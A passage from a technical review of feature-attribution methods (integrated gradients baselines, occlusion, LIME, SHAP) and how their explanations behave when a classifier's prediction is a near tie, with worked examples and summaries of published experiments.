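Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, argue for a baseline on the boundary because the model's output there gives a decision-maker no reason to choose either way. To pick one point, they set every feature that raises the score to the same percentile of its distribution, p, and every feature that lowers it to the percentile 100 − p, then adjust p until the model is neutral. If the running example's features are all normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread, this gives each feature's median, (0, 0, 0) again, so a neutral baseline can leave all the cancellation in place.

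They tested the idea with small neural networks. On 100 synthetic datasets, the neutral baseline gave slightly worse feature rankings than baselines drawn from the data, but on a dataset of credit card defaults it gave the best rankings. It was also the only baseline with which the model's log-odds always shrank steadily to zero as they removed features. The log-odds had to end at zero because an input with every feature removed is the baseline itself, which they had chosen to be neutral. Searching for a neutral baseline takes exponentially more computation as layers are added.

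Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend the closest boundary point that lies among the training data. Their algorithm finds candidates as follows:

1. Start at an input and see which class the model predicts.
2. Move towards a randomly chosen training example of the other class. The step is larger the further the predicted probability is from one half.
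3. Repeat, switching direction whenever the predicted class changes, until the probability is one half.
4. Collect many such points and use the one closest to the input being explained.

Moving towards real examples keeps the candidates near the data, which an adversarial search is not designed to do. But in an image with thousands of pixels, the closest candidate may be much further away than the true nearest tie.

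Morasso and colleagues count it as an advantage that the closest boundary point gives only positive scores. For a linear model this follows from the formula above, but a curved model can give a negative score. Take the margin (0.1x1 + x2)(1 − 0.4x1) at the input (0.1, 1). The nearest tie is (0, 0), and the scores for x1 and x2 are −0.010 and 0.980. The negative score is small because it requires the gradient to turn away from the boundary's normal along the path, and the gradient has less distance in which to turn when the boundary is close.

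When all scores are positive, the sign also no longer shows whether raising a feature would help the winner. Morasso and colleagues therefore advise looking at the two factors of each score separately. In the running example, the average gradient is (2, −1.9, 0) and the displacement is (0.026, −0.025, 0). The negative gradient shows that x2 counts against A, and the negative displacement shows that x2 is slightly lower at the input than at the nearest tie. Looking at both factors is an improvement on looking only at their product, and it takes no extra computation because the method already computes them.

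Their evidence is weaker than a reader would expect for "guidelines". They used two other programs to confirm that the algorithm finds the boundary, but they tested the attributions only by comparing examples on synthetic data with two classes.

### Paths that cross the boundary

In a nonlinear model, the winner can change several times between the baseline and the input. To see what this does to an attribution, add a wave to the running example's margin:

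m = 2x1 − 1.9x2 + sin(4πx1)

The wave is zero when x1 is 0 or 1, so the margin is still 0 at the zero baseline and 0.1 at the input. The straight path between them crosses the boundary four times. A leads at first, by up to about 1. The lead passes to B a quarter of the way along, back to A near the middle, to B again after three quarters, and to A just before the end.

Integrated gradients gives (2, −1.9, 0), as it does without the wave. The rises and falls caused by x1 cancel within x1's score, so the cancellation ratio is still 39 and doesn't reveal them.

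Boundary crossings change the scores when they involve different features. The classifier that predicts A when either of two features exceeds 1 has the margin max(x1, x2) − 1. At the input (0.5, 1.02), A wins by 0.02 because of x2 alone. With the nearest tie, (0.5, 1), as the baseline, the attribution is (0, 0.02). The point (1, 0) is also a tie, but there the margin depends on x1. On the path from (1, 0) to the input, x1 falls below 1 and the prediction becomes B, then returns to A when x2 rises past 1. The attribution from this baseline is (−0.33, 0.35), with a cancellation ratio of 34.

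Morasso and colleagues show similar cases, call such attributions corrupted, and conclude that the path must not cross the boundary on its way to the input. "Corrupted" seems too strong, because −0.33 and 0.35 accurately describe how a tie that depended on x1 became a narrow win that depends on x2. But few people who ask why A won want to know this, so avoiding such paths is sensible.

A small total can also hide large scores on part of a path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using a zero baseline and the logit of the labelled class. They split each path at the point where the logit first passed 99% of its total change. The remaining stretch accounts for only 1% of the change, so its scores have to sum to almost nothing. They were nevertheless about as large as the scores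 from the first part:

| Network | Length of the last stretch, as a share of the path | Size of its scores, relative to the first part | Its cancellation ratio, relative to the first part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 1.60 | 159 |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 1.07 | 106 |
| VGG-19 | 24% | 0.80 | 79 |

The last column follows from the one before it. The first part's total is 99 times larger, so we multiply the relative size of the scores by 99.

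Miglani and colleagues studied single logits rather than margins and did not look for near ties, but the last stretch resembles a near tie in that its two ends have almost the same logit. The experiment shows that real networks can produce large attribution scores that cancel between two such points.

When they split the path at 90% instead, the scores from the last stretch were also less faithful and more sensitive to small changes in the image, so they keep only the part of the path before the split. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) is based on a similar idea, that the useful gradients come from where the logit changes quickly.

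Both remedies rely on the score making one large rise and then levelling off, but the margin in a near tie may not follow that pattern. In the example with the wave, 90% of the total is 0.09, and the margin first passes this after 0.7% of the path. Keeping only that part of the path would give attributions of (0.103, −0.013, 0) and discard all four crossings. Miglani and colleagues also suggest plotting the model's output along the path, which works better here because the plot would show every point where the winning class changes.

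### A near-zero score, or an average of many baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. The attributions then add up to approximately the input's own score, so one can read them as dividing up that score without mentioning the baseline.

When the input is a near tie, the baseline's margin counts as near zero only if it is small compared with the input's margin. A baseline margin of 0.2 is small compared with logits of about 6, but it is twice the input's margin of 0.1, which is enough to reverse the sign of the total attribution.

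The advice also depends on the target. Sundararajan and colleagues have in mind a score between 0 and 1, such as a probability. With two classes, a baseline that gives A a probability near zero is a clear B, so it is not neutral. The total for the running example would then be about 0.525, the whole rise in A's probability, and a small change of baseline could not reverse its sign. This baseline suits someone who wants to know what moved the model from a clear B to a narrow A. For the margin, the equivalent is a baseline that clearly belongs to the rival class, which Sarpong and Commey list as a way to get a counterfactual attribution.

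Averaging over many baselines removes the need to pick one. Expected Gradients, for example, averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. For a linear model, this gives the same result as using the average baseline once:

average of w_i (x_i − b_i) = w_i (x_i − average of b_i)

If the average is (0.1, 0, 0), the result is (1.8, −1.9, 0), and the reversal is back.

More generally, the total is the input's margin minus the average margin of the baselines. If the baselines are a bank's applicants, and the bank approves most of them, their average margin may be well above zero. Someone who is barely approved will then get a negative total, because the attribution explains why they did worse than average. The applicant may find this useful, but it does not explain the approval.

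Averaging over baselines also needs a large sample when the total is small. If the running example's features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average margin of 100 random baselines has a standard error of 0.28, nearly three times the margin at the input. Two samples of baselines could easily give totals of opposite sign, and so could two samples of the background rows that SHAP uses.

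### Choosing a prediction instead of an input

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines an uninformative baseline by the model's output: it should give every class the same probability. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, take this further and choose only the prediction, leaving an algorithm to find the input. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the square root of each class's probability. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, so every possible prediction is a point on a sphere.
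2. Draw the shortest arc from the model's prediction to the point where all classes are equally likely. The length of this arc is proportional to the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.
3. Change the input in small steps so that its prediction follows the arc. For images, extra terms keep the changes smooth.
4. Add up the gradients of the winning logit along the route that the input took.

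With two classes, equal probabilities are a tie. The running example's prediction depends only on its margin, so without the smoothing terms the input moves straight along the boundary normal. If the algorithm reaches the tie, it ends at (0.974, 1.025, 1), the nearest boundary point. Attributing the margin would then give (0.053, 0.047, 0) again. But Martino and Tschiatschek attribute the winning logit, which gives (0.079, −0.025, 0), so x2 counts against A again, and the explanation still depends on the choice of target even with this more sophisticated baseline.

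With 1,000 classes, equal probabilities are far from a near tie between two of them. All margins are zero at equal probabilities, so the scores for the margin must sum to the input's small margin. Because the path to the input is long, many positive and negative contributions can cancel along it. Martino and Tschiatschek mention that a tie between two chosen classes could serve as the reference instead. That seems better suited to near ties, but their experiments use only equal probabilities.

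Their algorithm may also stop before it reaches the reference. Completeness then holds for the input it reached, apart from numerical error. This could matter a great deal for a near tie, because an endpoint where A leads by 0.2 instead of 0 would reverse the sign of the total. They reported the mismatch between the endpoint and the reference separately, and found that limiting the size of each step usually made the sum more accurate but the mismatch worse.

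Tests on six ImageNet networks measured whether the size of the scores kept pace with the model's confidence as pixels were added. FRInGe did better than ten existing methods on five of the networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients. But when the images were changed slightly, FRInGe's attributions were typically less stable than those of integrated gradients on four networks and more stable on the other two.

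### How much the baseline matters on ImageNet

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18 network: an all-zero image, an image filled with the average colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph. It reports the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. It tests ordinary integrated gradients and two variants that replace the straight path. Guided integrated gradients first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and spectral integrated gradients adds the image's broad structure before its details.

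| Method | Zero | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients. But each method did best with a different baseline, so the table doesn't show that blurring is better in general. The spectral path was the least sensitive to the choice of baseline.

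The best baseline also varies between networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested its own variant of integrated gradients on ResNet101 and EVA-02. Baselines of a single fixed colour gave results close to those of a black image on both networks. A baseline of Gaussian noise barely affected how well the attributions located the object on ResNet101, but it cut their overlap with the object by three quarters on EVA-02.

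Neither test separated the images by margin. Kim and colleagues also used the probability of a single class as the target, so with most baselines the attributions for a near tie between two classes at about 0.45 each would still have added up to a large total. Their scores show that the baseline strongly affects how well integrated gradients ranks pixels on an average photograph, but not how often a change of baseline reverses the explanation of a narrow win. Measuring that would require attributing the margin and comparing near ties with clear wins in the same network.

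## What do occlusion, LIME and SHAP report when removing a feature changes the winner?

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove features and record how the output changes. In a near tie, the margin is smaller than the individual feature contributions that produce it, so removing one feature is often enough to change the winner. Many of the recorded outputs therefore come from the other side of the decision boundary.

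### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature at a time. With a zero baseline, it gives these results for the running example:

| Feature set to zero | Logit A | Logit B | A's lead over B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| x1 | 3.0 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.130 |
| x2 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| x3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.525 |

Removing x1 lowers A's lead by 2, so B wins. Removing x2 raises the lead by 1.9. Removing x3 lowers both logits by 2, so the lead and the probability don't change.

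The target has to refer to the same class throughout. Suppose a program instead records the probability of whichever class wins. Removing x1 changes the recorded value from 0.525 for A to 0.870 for B. The program then gives x1 a score of −0.345 and x2 a score of −0.356, as if both features had made the model less sure of A. If the target is always the probability of A, the scores are 0.395 and −0.356.

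When A leads B by only 0.1, a change of winner is not very informative, because removing any feature that adds more than 0.1 to A's lead will cause one. For example, if twenty features each added 0.5 to the lead and one subtracted 9.9, removing any of the twenty would make B win. The size of the change in A's lead is more informative, because it shows which features contributed most.

### SHAP values for the probability

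The occlusion scores for the probability sum to 0.039, but the probability at the input is only 0.025 higher than at the baseline. SHAP values do sum to 0.025. Since x3 never changes the probability, only four sets of features matter. The probability of A is 0.500 with neither x1 nor x2 present, 0.881 with x1 alone, 0.130 with x2 alone and 0.525 with both. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can arrive:

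| Order | Change when x1 is added | Change when x2 is added |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 0.381 | −0.356 |
| x2 first | 0.395 | −0.370 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.388 | −0.363 |

Each SHAP value is about 15 times the total, and the cancellation ratio is 30. Adding x1 first gives A a fairly high probability, and adding x2 then brings the model back to a near tie. The SHAP values are large because they average these changes.

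Occlusion and SHAP can also miss what happens close to the input. Adding the previous section's wave, sin(4πx1), to the margin again changes none of the scores above, because the wave is zero when x1 is 0 or 1, the only values of x1 that the two methods use here. But near the input, the wave makes A's lead change about seven times as fast with x1. Lowering x1 by 0.007 is then enough to make B win, compared with 0.05 without the wave.

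Occlusion and SHAP can also have an advantage over the input gradient. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x3) to the margin made x3 the top feature for the input gradient, although it changed almost no decisions. Occlusion and SHAP would give x3 a score of at most 0.001 for the margin.

### How LIME samples and fits

LIME is designed to explain a prediction locally, so it might describe the nearby boundary better. How local the explanation is depends on which altered copies of the input LIME makes and how it weights them when it fits its linear formula. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, gives the standard weight as e^(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls.

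For the running example, let the copies be all eight combinations of present and absent features, with D² equal to the number of features removed. When the target is the probability of A and the fit has no penalty, x1's coefficient is a weighted average of two changes: 0.395 with x2 present and 0.381 with x2 absent. A very narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on the first, which is occlusion's score. A very wide kernel weights them equally and gives 0.388, the SHAP value. (With more than two relevant features, equal weights would not generally give SHAP values.)

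Narrowing the kernel moves LIME towards occlusion, but LIME still can't describe anything closer to the input than the removal of a whole feature. *GLIME* (2023) makes the same criticism of LIME for images, where the altered copies are generally far from the original, so giving more weight to the closest copies can't make up for the lack of nearby ones.

For tabular data, LIME can draw new feature values from a normal distribution instead of switching features off. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) describes this distribution as having the mean and standard deviation of the original data, wherever the input lies. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes it as centred on the input. In both cases, a wide distribution makes LIME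 describe the model's behaviour over much of the dataset.

LIME with a wide kernel can mislead even when the input is almost on the boundary. Suppose a classifier predicts A when either x1 or x2 exceeds 1, and the input is (1.02, 0.20). The boundary is 0.02 away, and near the input it depends only on x1. But if x1 and x2 have the same distribution in the data, and LIME samples from that distribution, it gives both features almost equal coefficients. The coefficients reflect the features' equal importance over the whole dataset, even though x2 would have to rise by 0.8 before it had any effect on this prediction.

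Laugel and colleagues found this problem in a random forest trained on the half-moons dataset, in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They plotted LIME's estimate of the boundary, the line along which its linear formula equals 0.5. For three inputs in different parts of the dataset, the lines had similar slopes, although the boundary near each input ran in a different direction. At one of these inputs, LIME's line sloped upwards where the nearest boundary sloped downwards. LIME had apparently fitted the overall division between the crescents.

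They also measured local fidelity, or how well LIME's formula separates the classes the model predicts within a given radius of the input. Fidelity was much lower for small radii than for large ones, the opposite of what one would want from a local explanation.

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that, in tests on synthetic data with eight features, a smaller sampling range helped LIME find features that were important only near the input, while a larger range favoured features important across the dataset.

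### Sampling around the nearest boundary point

Laugel and colleagues argue that adjusting the range is not enough, because a small neighbourhood around the input may contain only one predicted class. They move the centre of the samples to the boundary instead:

1. Generate points in a growing sphere around the input until the model assigns one of them to the other class.
2. Draw samples uniformly from a ball around that point.
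3. Fit a linear formula to the model's predictions on these samples.

They compared this with standard LIME and with a version whose kernel width they had tuned for each dataset. The average local fidelity was as follows, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Dataset | Standard LIME | LIME with a tuned kernel | Samples around the boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
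| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel, the simplest remedy, closed nearly all of the gap on half-moons, the dataset that illustrates the problem most clearly. On the other four datasets, sampling around the boundary point beat the tuned kernel by 0.09 to 0.15. The paper gives the radius for these scores as 0.05 in one place and 0.2 in another, so it isn't clear how local the test was.

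Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that this method doesn't specify how large the ball should be, and that one boundary point may not be enough to capture the boundary around the input. Both problems arise in the classifier that predicts A when either feature exceeds 1. At the input (1.02, 0.20), the nearest boundary point is (1, 0.20). A ball of radius 0.3 around that point contains only the part of the boundary where x1 = 1, so x1 gets all the credit. A ball of radius 2 also contains the corner and part of the boundary where x2 = 1, so x2 gets some credit. At (1.02, 1.00), the nearest boundary point is the corner itself, and the two features get equal credit however small the ball is.

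*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) tests explanations by moving each input in the direction an explanation gives and measuring how far it must go to cross the boundary, instead of measuring fidelity. On four tabular datasets, the paper's own method, which is designed to fit the boundary, needed the shortest distance. LIME came second, and MAPLE, another method that fits local linear models, came last. On three of the datasets, a significant share of MAPLE's directions never crossed the boundary, even when its formula closely matched the model's probabilities. A good fit to the probabilities around an input therefore doesn't guarantee a good description of the boundary. The paper notes that this comparison favours its own method, because LIME and MAPLE were designed to fit probabilities.

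Later variants also sample near the boundary. Knab and colleagues describe US-LIME as generating samples first and then concentrating on those close to the boundary. This avoids searching for a single nearest point, but a sample close to the boundary can still be far from the input, so samples near the input also need higher weights.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) introduced BorderLIME in *ExpProof*. They wanted a bank to be able to prove to a customer that it had computed an explanation correctly, without revealing its model. Proving the growing-sphere search took too much computation, so they replaced it with a search along a few random straight lines. The algorithm takes small steps along each line until the predicted class changes, then runs LIME around the closest point it has found.

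BorderLIME was tested on neural networks for three datasets about income and credit, using 50 inputs from each. Faithfulness was measured as the share of 1,000 points near each input for which LIME's formula and the network predicted the same class. With 300 samples for the fit, BorderLIME was at least as faithful as standard LIME and sometimes better. Generating the proof took 4.85 minutes for BorderLIME and 1.17 minutes for standard LIME.

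BorderLIME's search started with only five random lines per input. With 20 features and a flat boundary, the closest crossing among five such lines would typically be about four times as far from the input as the nearest boundary point. BorderLIME may therefore explain a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest.

This evidence also doesn't show which LIME variant is best. Knab and colleagues found that many papers on new variants compare them only with standard LIME, and that code was unavailable for about half of the methods.

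### Does a near tie help LIME?

Yadav and colleagues say that when an input is far from the boundary, the samples around it all belong to one class, which makes the explanation "vacuous". This suggests that inputs near the boundary should be the easiest for LIME.

In the running example, suppose LIME adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each feature, as in some tests of LIME. B wins for 43% of the samples, or about 128 out of 300. If x2 were 0.1 instead of 1, A would lead by 1.81 and B would win for one sample in 2,000, so most sets of 300 would contain no samples where B wins.

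This difference matters if LIME fits the predicted classes, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. With many samples and equal weights, its coefficients would be about (1.42, −1.35, 0) for the near tie and (0.007, −0.006, 0) for the clear win. Both sets point along the boundary normal, but the second is so small that sampling error or a penalty on the coefficients could easily hide it. LIME can therefore explain the decision itself at the near tie, even though the decision's gradient is zero.

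Whether the samples cross the decision boundary matters much less if LIME fits probabilities, because these vary even among samples with the same predicted class. In the clear win, the probability of A changes about half as fast with the margin as it does in the near tie, but that is still easily enough for a good fit. The explanation becomes uninformative only when the probability barely changes across the samples.

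Boundary sampling should also help less when the input is near the boundary. In the running example, the nearest boundary point is 0.036 away, less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, so moving the samples there would barely change them. Any benefit should come mainly from inputs with clearer predictions. Yadav and colleagues' results are averages over inputs, so they don't show which inputs benefited.

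LIME's fidelity test is more demanding near a tie. A formula that always predicted A would explain nothing, yet it would agree with the model on more than 99.9% of the nearby points in the clear win and on only 57% in the near tie. High fidelity is therefore better evidence that LIME has found the boundary when the classes are nearly tied.

However, samples can include both classes without being local. In Laugel and colleagues' half-moons example, LIME sampled from the whole dataset, which contains plenty of both classes, and LIME's boundary still had the wrong slope.

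Different sampling rules may also explain why LIME and SHAP disagree. Poyiadzi and colleagues show one census record for which LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same random forest. They argue that such explanations aren't directly comparable, because the methods collect different information from the model.

### Probability or log-odds?

All these methods also need a scale for the target. With two classes, the log-odds are the margin, and the probability is an S-shaped function of the margin that is almost straight around a tie:

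| Margin | Probability | Straight line with the same slope at the tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.500 |

If a method makes only small changes around a near tie, it doesn't matter much whether the target is the probability or the log-odds, because both rank the features the same way. The probability's scores are about a quarter of the log-odds' scores.

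A near tie also reduces saturation, in which the probability is so close to 1 that removing an important feature barely changes it. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which is enough to classify it as urgent. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability would fall only from 0.989 to 0.943. If the log-odds started at 0.1, the same loss of 1.7 would lower the probability from 0.525 to 0.168.

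But removing a feature can easily move the log-odds beyond the straight part of the probability curve. If the log-odds start at 0.1, removing a feature that contributes 4 lowers the probability by 0.505, and removing one that contributes 8 lowers it by 0.525. The second feature contributes twice as much to the log-odds but looks only slightly more important when measured by the change in probability. This effect is small in the running example because x1 and x2 contribute similar amounts. The ratio between their SHAP values is 1.07 for the probability and 1.05 for the margin.

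The ranking can also change, even when the prediction is close to 0.5. Take a model with log-odds 9x1 + 4x2 − 12.9 and the input (1, 1), where A has a probability of 0.525. Suppose the background data for SHAP consist of the row (0, 1) and two copies of (1, 0). The SHAP values are:

| Target | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Probability | 0.17 | 0.34 |

When the attributions are measured in log-odds, x1 ranks first because it makes a very large difference compared with one row. The extra log-odds from x1 hardly change the probability of A, which is already almost zero at (0, 1). x2 therefore ranks first when they are measured in probability, because it makes a difference large enough to matter compared with two rows.

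Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that the order of the most important features across a dataset depended on whether they explained the log-odds or the probability. They used TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. For the probability, they rescaled the log-odds attributions rather than computing SHAP values directly. For each background row, they multiplied these attributions by the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds, and then averaged over the rows.

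With a single baseline, this rescaling can't change the ranking, because it multiplies every feature's score by the same number. In the running example, the rescaled scores are (0.500, −0.475, 0) and the exact SHAP values are (0.388, −0.363, 0), and both sum to 0.025. The rescaled scores are larger in magnitude because the multiplier depends only on the small change between the baseline and the input, so it doesn't reflect how the curve flattens when x1 or x2 is present alone.

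The most recent comparison is in Delaunay's audit and covers language models that return a probability for each of several listed options instead of writing an answer. The audit runs KernelSHAP as usual but converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before fitting the regression. It limits p to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to avoid infinite values, which keeps the log-odds between −9.21 and 9.21.

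In one test, the instructions told the model to classify a medical note as urgent if it contained certain code words. The correct explanation was therefore known. The table shows the average share of the code words that each method ranked at the top, for cases where the model followed the rule:

| Method | Either of two words is enough | Any of three words is enough | Both of two words are needed |
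|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 71% | 64% | 100% |
| LIME | 89% | 57% | 98% |
| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Occlusion did badly when one code word was enough for the classification, because the other code words kept the probability high after one was removed. KernelSHAP avoided this by also testing combinations in which the others were missing. Switching from probabilities to log-odds made almost no difference to the ranking.

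Switching from probabilities to log-odds made more difference to a second task, working out from pairs of words whether they were substitutes or were needed together. For the rule with three interchangeable words, the success rate rose from 57% to 89%. For the rule that required two words together, the success rate fell from 100% to 92%, because log-odds exaggerate small fluctuations in probabilities near zero.

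On ordinary text, the result depended on whether the test measured log-odds or probability. Delaunay removed the top-ranked words and measured how far the model's output fell. The log-odds version did better when the fall was measured in log-odds, but there was no significant difference when it was measured in probability. This is weak evidence for either version, since one would expect each to do well on its own scale.

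The audit does not report results for near ties separately. On a yes-or-no question about whether one sentence follows from another, removing the top-ranked words lowered the probability by an average of 0.563 with the probability version and 0.497 with the log-odds version. Delaunay attributes the difference to inputs on which the model was only moderately confident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.85. But the model's average confidence on this question was 0.93, so most of the inputs were probably above that range.

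The suggested mechanism is still plausible. Delaunay thinks that removing words sometimes pushed the log-odds close to their lower limit, which would give those samples a large influence on the fit. A fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, which is 23 times the running example's margin. For a near tie, a fit to log-odds can therefore give a lot of weight to differences between samples where the original winner has already lost decisively.

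With more than two classes, the log-odds that Delaunay uses compare the winner with all the other classes combined, so a probability of 0.5 doesn't mark a tie between the top two classes. In the earlier three-class example, A wins with a probability of 0.367, but its log-odds are −0.55. The logarithm of p_A/p_B is more useful for a near tie between A and B. It equals A's logit minus B's, so occlusion, LIME and SHAP can explain A's lead over B even when the model outputs only probabilities.

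## Are attributions less stable for nearly tied predictions?

Most studies comparing uncertain and confident predictions find that attributions vary more for the uncertain ones, though some results show the opposite. The reason is less clear. A small change to the input can change which feature ranks highest by changing the predicted class, changing the gradient, or reversing the order of two features with similar scores. Only the first requires a nearby decision boundary.

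### A new winner, a new gradient or a swap of ranks

Many programs explain whichever class the model predicts. In the running example, lowering x1 from 1 to 0.94 changes the logits to 5.82 for A and 5.84 for B, so the model now predicts B. Such a program then switches from explaining logit A to explaining logit B, and with a zero baseline its attribution changes from (3, 1, 2) to (0.94, 2.9, 2). Feature x1 falls from first place to last. But the model behaves the same way at both inputs, since both logits are linear and have constant gradients. If the program had kept explaining logit A, x1's score would only have fallen from 3 to 2.82.

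How much the attribution changes depends on the target. The last column gives the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores:

| Target | x1 = 1 | x1 = 0.94 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's logit | (3, 1, 2) | (0.94, 2.9, 2) | 2.80 |
| Logit A | (3, 1, 2) | (2.82, 1, 2) | 0.18 |
| The winner's lead | (2, −1.9, 0) | (−1.88, 1.9, 0) | 5.43 |
| A's lead over B | (2, −1.9, 0) | (1.88, −1.9, 0) | 0.12 |

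The attributions for the winner's lead change most, because every nonzero score reverses sign when B becomes the predicted class. Choosing which class to explain in advance prevents both large changes.

The scores for A's lead over B change least, but the largest by absolute size still switches from x1 to x2, because 1.88 is smaller than 1.9. The ranks swap at the same moment as the winner changes because A's lead here is the difference in size between two opposing scores. With more features, the ranks can swap without the winner changing, or the winner can change without the ranks swapping.

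Features can also swap ranks far from the boundary. If x2 is 0.1 instead of 1, A leads by 1.81 for any value of x3. Raising x3 from 1.49 to 1.51 then changes logit A's attribution from (3, 0.1, 2.98) to (3, 0.1, 3.02), which makes x3 the top feature without changing the gradient.

A change of gradient needs a nonlinear model. It doesn't need a nearby boundary either, as the classifier based on max(x1, x2) showed.

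### Measures of stability

A common measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, compares an input x with nearby inputs x′ and takes the largest value of

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where φ(x) is the attribution at x. Unlike max-sensitivity, it divides the change in the attribution by the size of the step.

If the target is the winner's logit, this measure has no upper limit near a tie. Moving x1 from 0.951 to 0.949 in the running example changes the attribution by 2.69 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of about 1,345. A smaller step across the boundary would give a larger ratio. If the target is always logit A, the ratio never exceeds 3.

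Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, compare only inputs with the same predicted label, which rules out changes of winner. They also replace the distances with percentage changes. Their relative input stability is the largest value of

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

where the divisions by φ(x) and x work feature by feature. Despite the name, larger values mean less stability. Two related measures divide the change in the explanation by the percentage change in the network's hidden representation, or by the change in its logits.

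These two measures reflect the view that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns the same label to an input and all its altered copies, even though the hidden representations of some copies resemble those of the other class. A measure based only on inputs would penalise an attribution method for reflecting this difference.

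Relative input stability compares percentage changes, which causes a problem when a score is zero. For logit A, lowering x1 by 1% lowers x1's score by 1%, so relative input stability is 1, as it should be for a linear model. For the margin, x3's score is 0, so its percentage change is undefined. In a real model, scores close to zero could dominate the measure even when the important features have stable scores.

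Requiring the same label also excludes part of the neighbourhood. In the running example, the model predicts B for about 24% of the points within 0.1 of the input, so the measure would not detect any difference in the model's behaviour at those points.

### The same input with different background data

Hwang and colleagues made the most direct comparison between uncertain predictions, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and confident ones, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. They kept the model and the input fixed, so neither the predicted class nor the gradient at the input could change. For each prediction, they ran KernelSHAP five times with different sets of 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs.

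They measured disagreement in three ways: the distance between the scores, the overlap between the top three features, and rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top. As a baseline for the rankings, they also calculated the disagreement they would expect between two random variations on a common ranking.

Feature rankings generally varied more between runs for uncertain predictions than for confident ones. The rankings for confident predictions also varied, sometimes by more than the reference level. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting who will fall seriously behind on debts, rankings varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones in several types of model.

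Hwang and colleagues suggest that small gaps between features' scores could explain this. When all the scores are small and close together, a slight fluctuation can reorder them. The confidently refused loan applicant from the first section is an example. The model gave this applicant a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, but the four highest median scores were only 0.055, 0.050, 0.042 and 0.038. Over the five runs, the score for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. No feature reached the top three in more than three runs.

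The running example shows how both findings can arise. Suppose the background features vary independently with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and SHAP explains A's lead using 100 random rows. The scores of x1 and x2 average 2 and −1.9, but each has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across samples, so two runs disagree about the top feature 46% of the time. If x2 is 0.1, so that A wins clearly, the average scores are 2 and −0.19, and the runs almost never disagree.

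If the model's margin is instead 2x1 + 1.9x2, A leads by 3.9 at (1, 1, 1), but the runs still disagree 46% of the time because the sizes of the scores are as close as before. How often the runs disagree depends on the gap in size between the features' scores. This gap is always small when two opposing features produce a near tie, but it can also be small when one class clearly wins.

The background data may also help explain the reversal on Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of people belong to the positive class. If the average prediction is about 0.067, by completeness the SHAP scores for a confident prediction of 0.03 sum to −0.037, while those for a prediction of 0.5 sum to 0.433. In a balanced dataset, the prediction of 0.5 would have the smaller total. Small totals don't guarantee small scores, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Hwang and colleagues don't claim that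 the imbalance caused the reversal.

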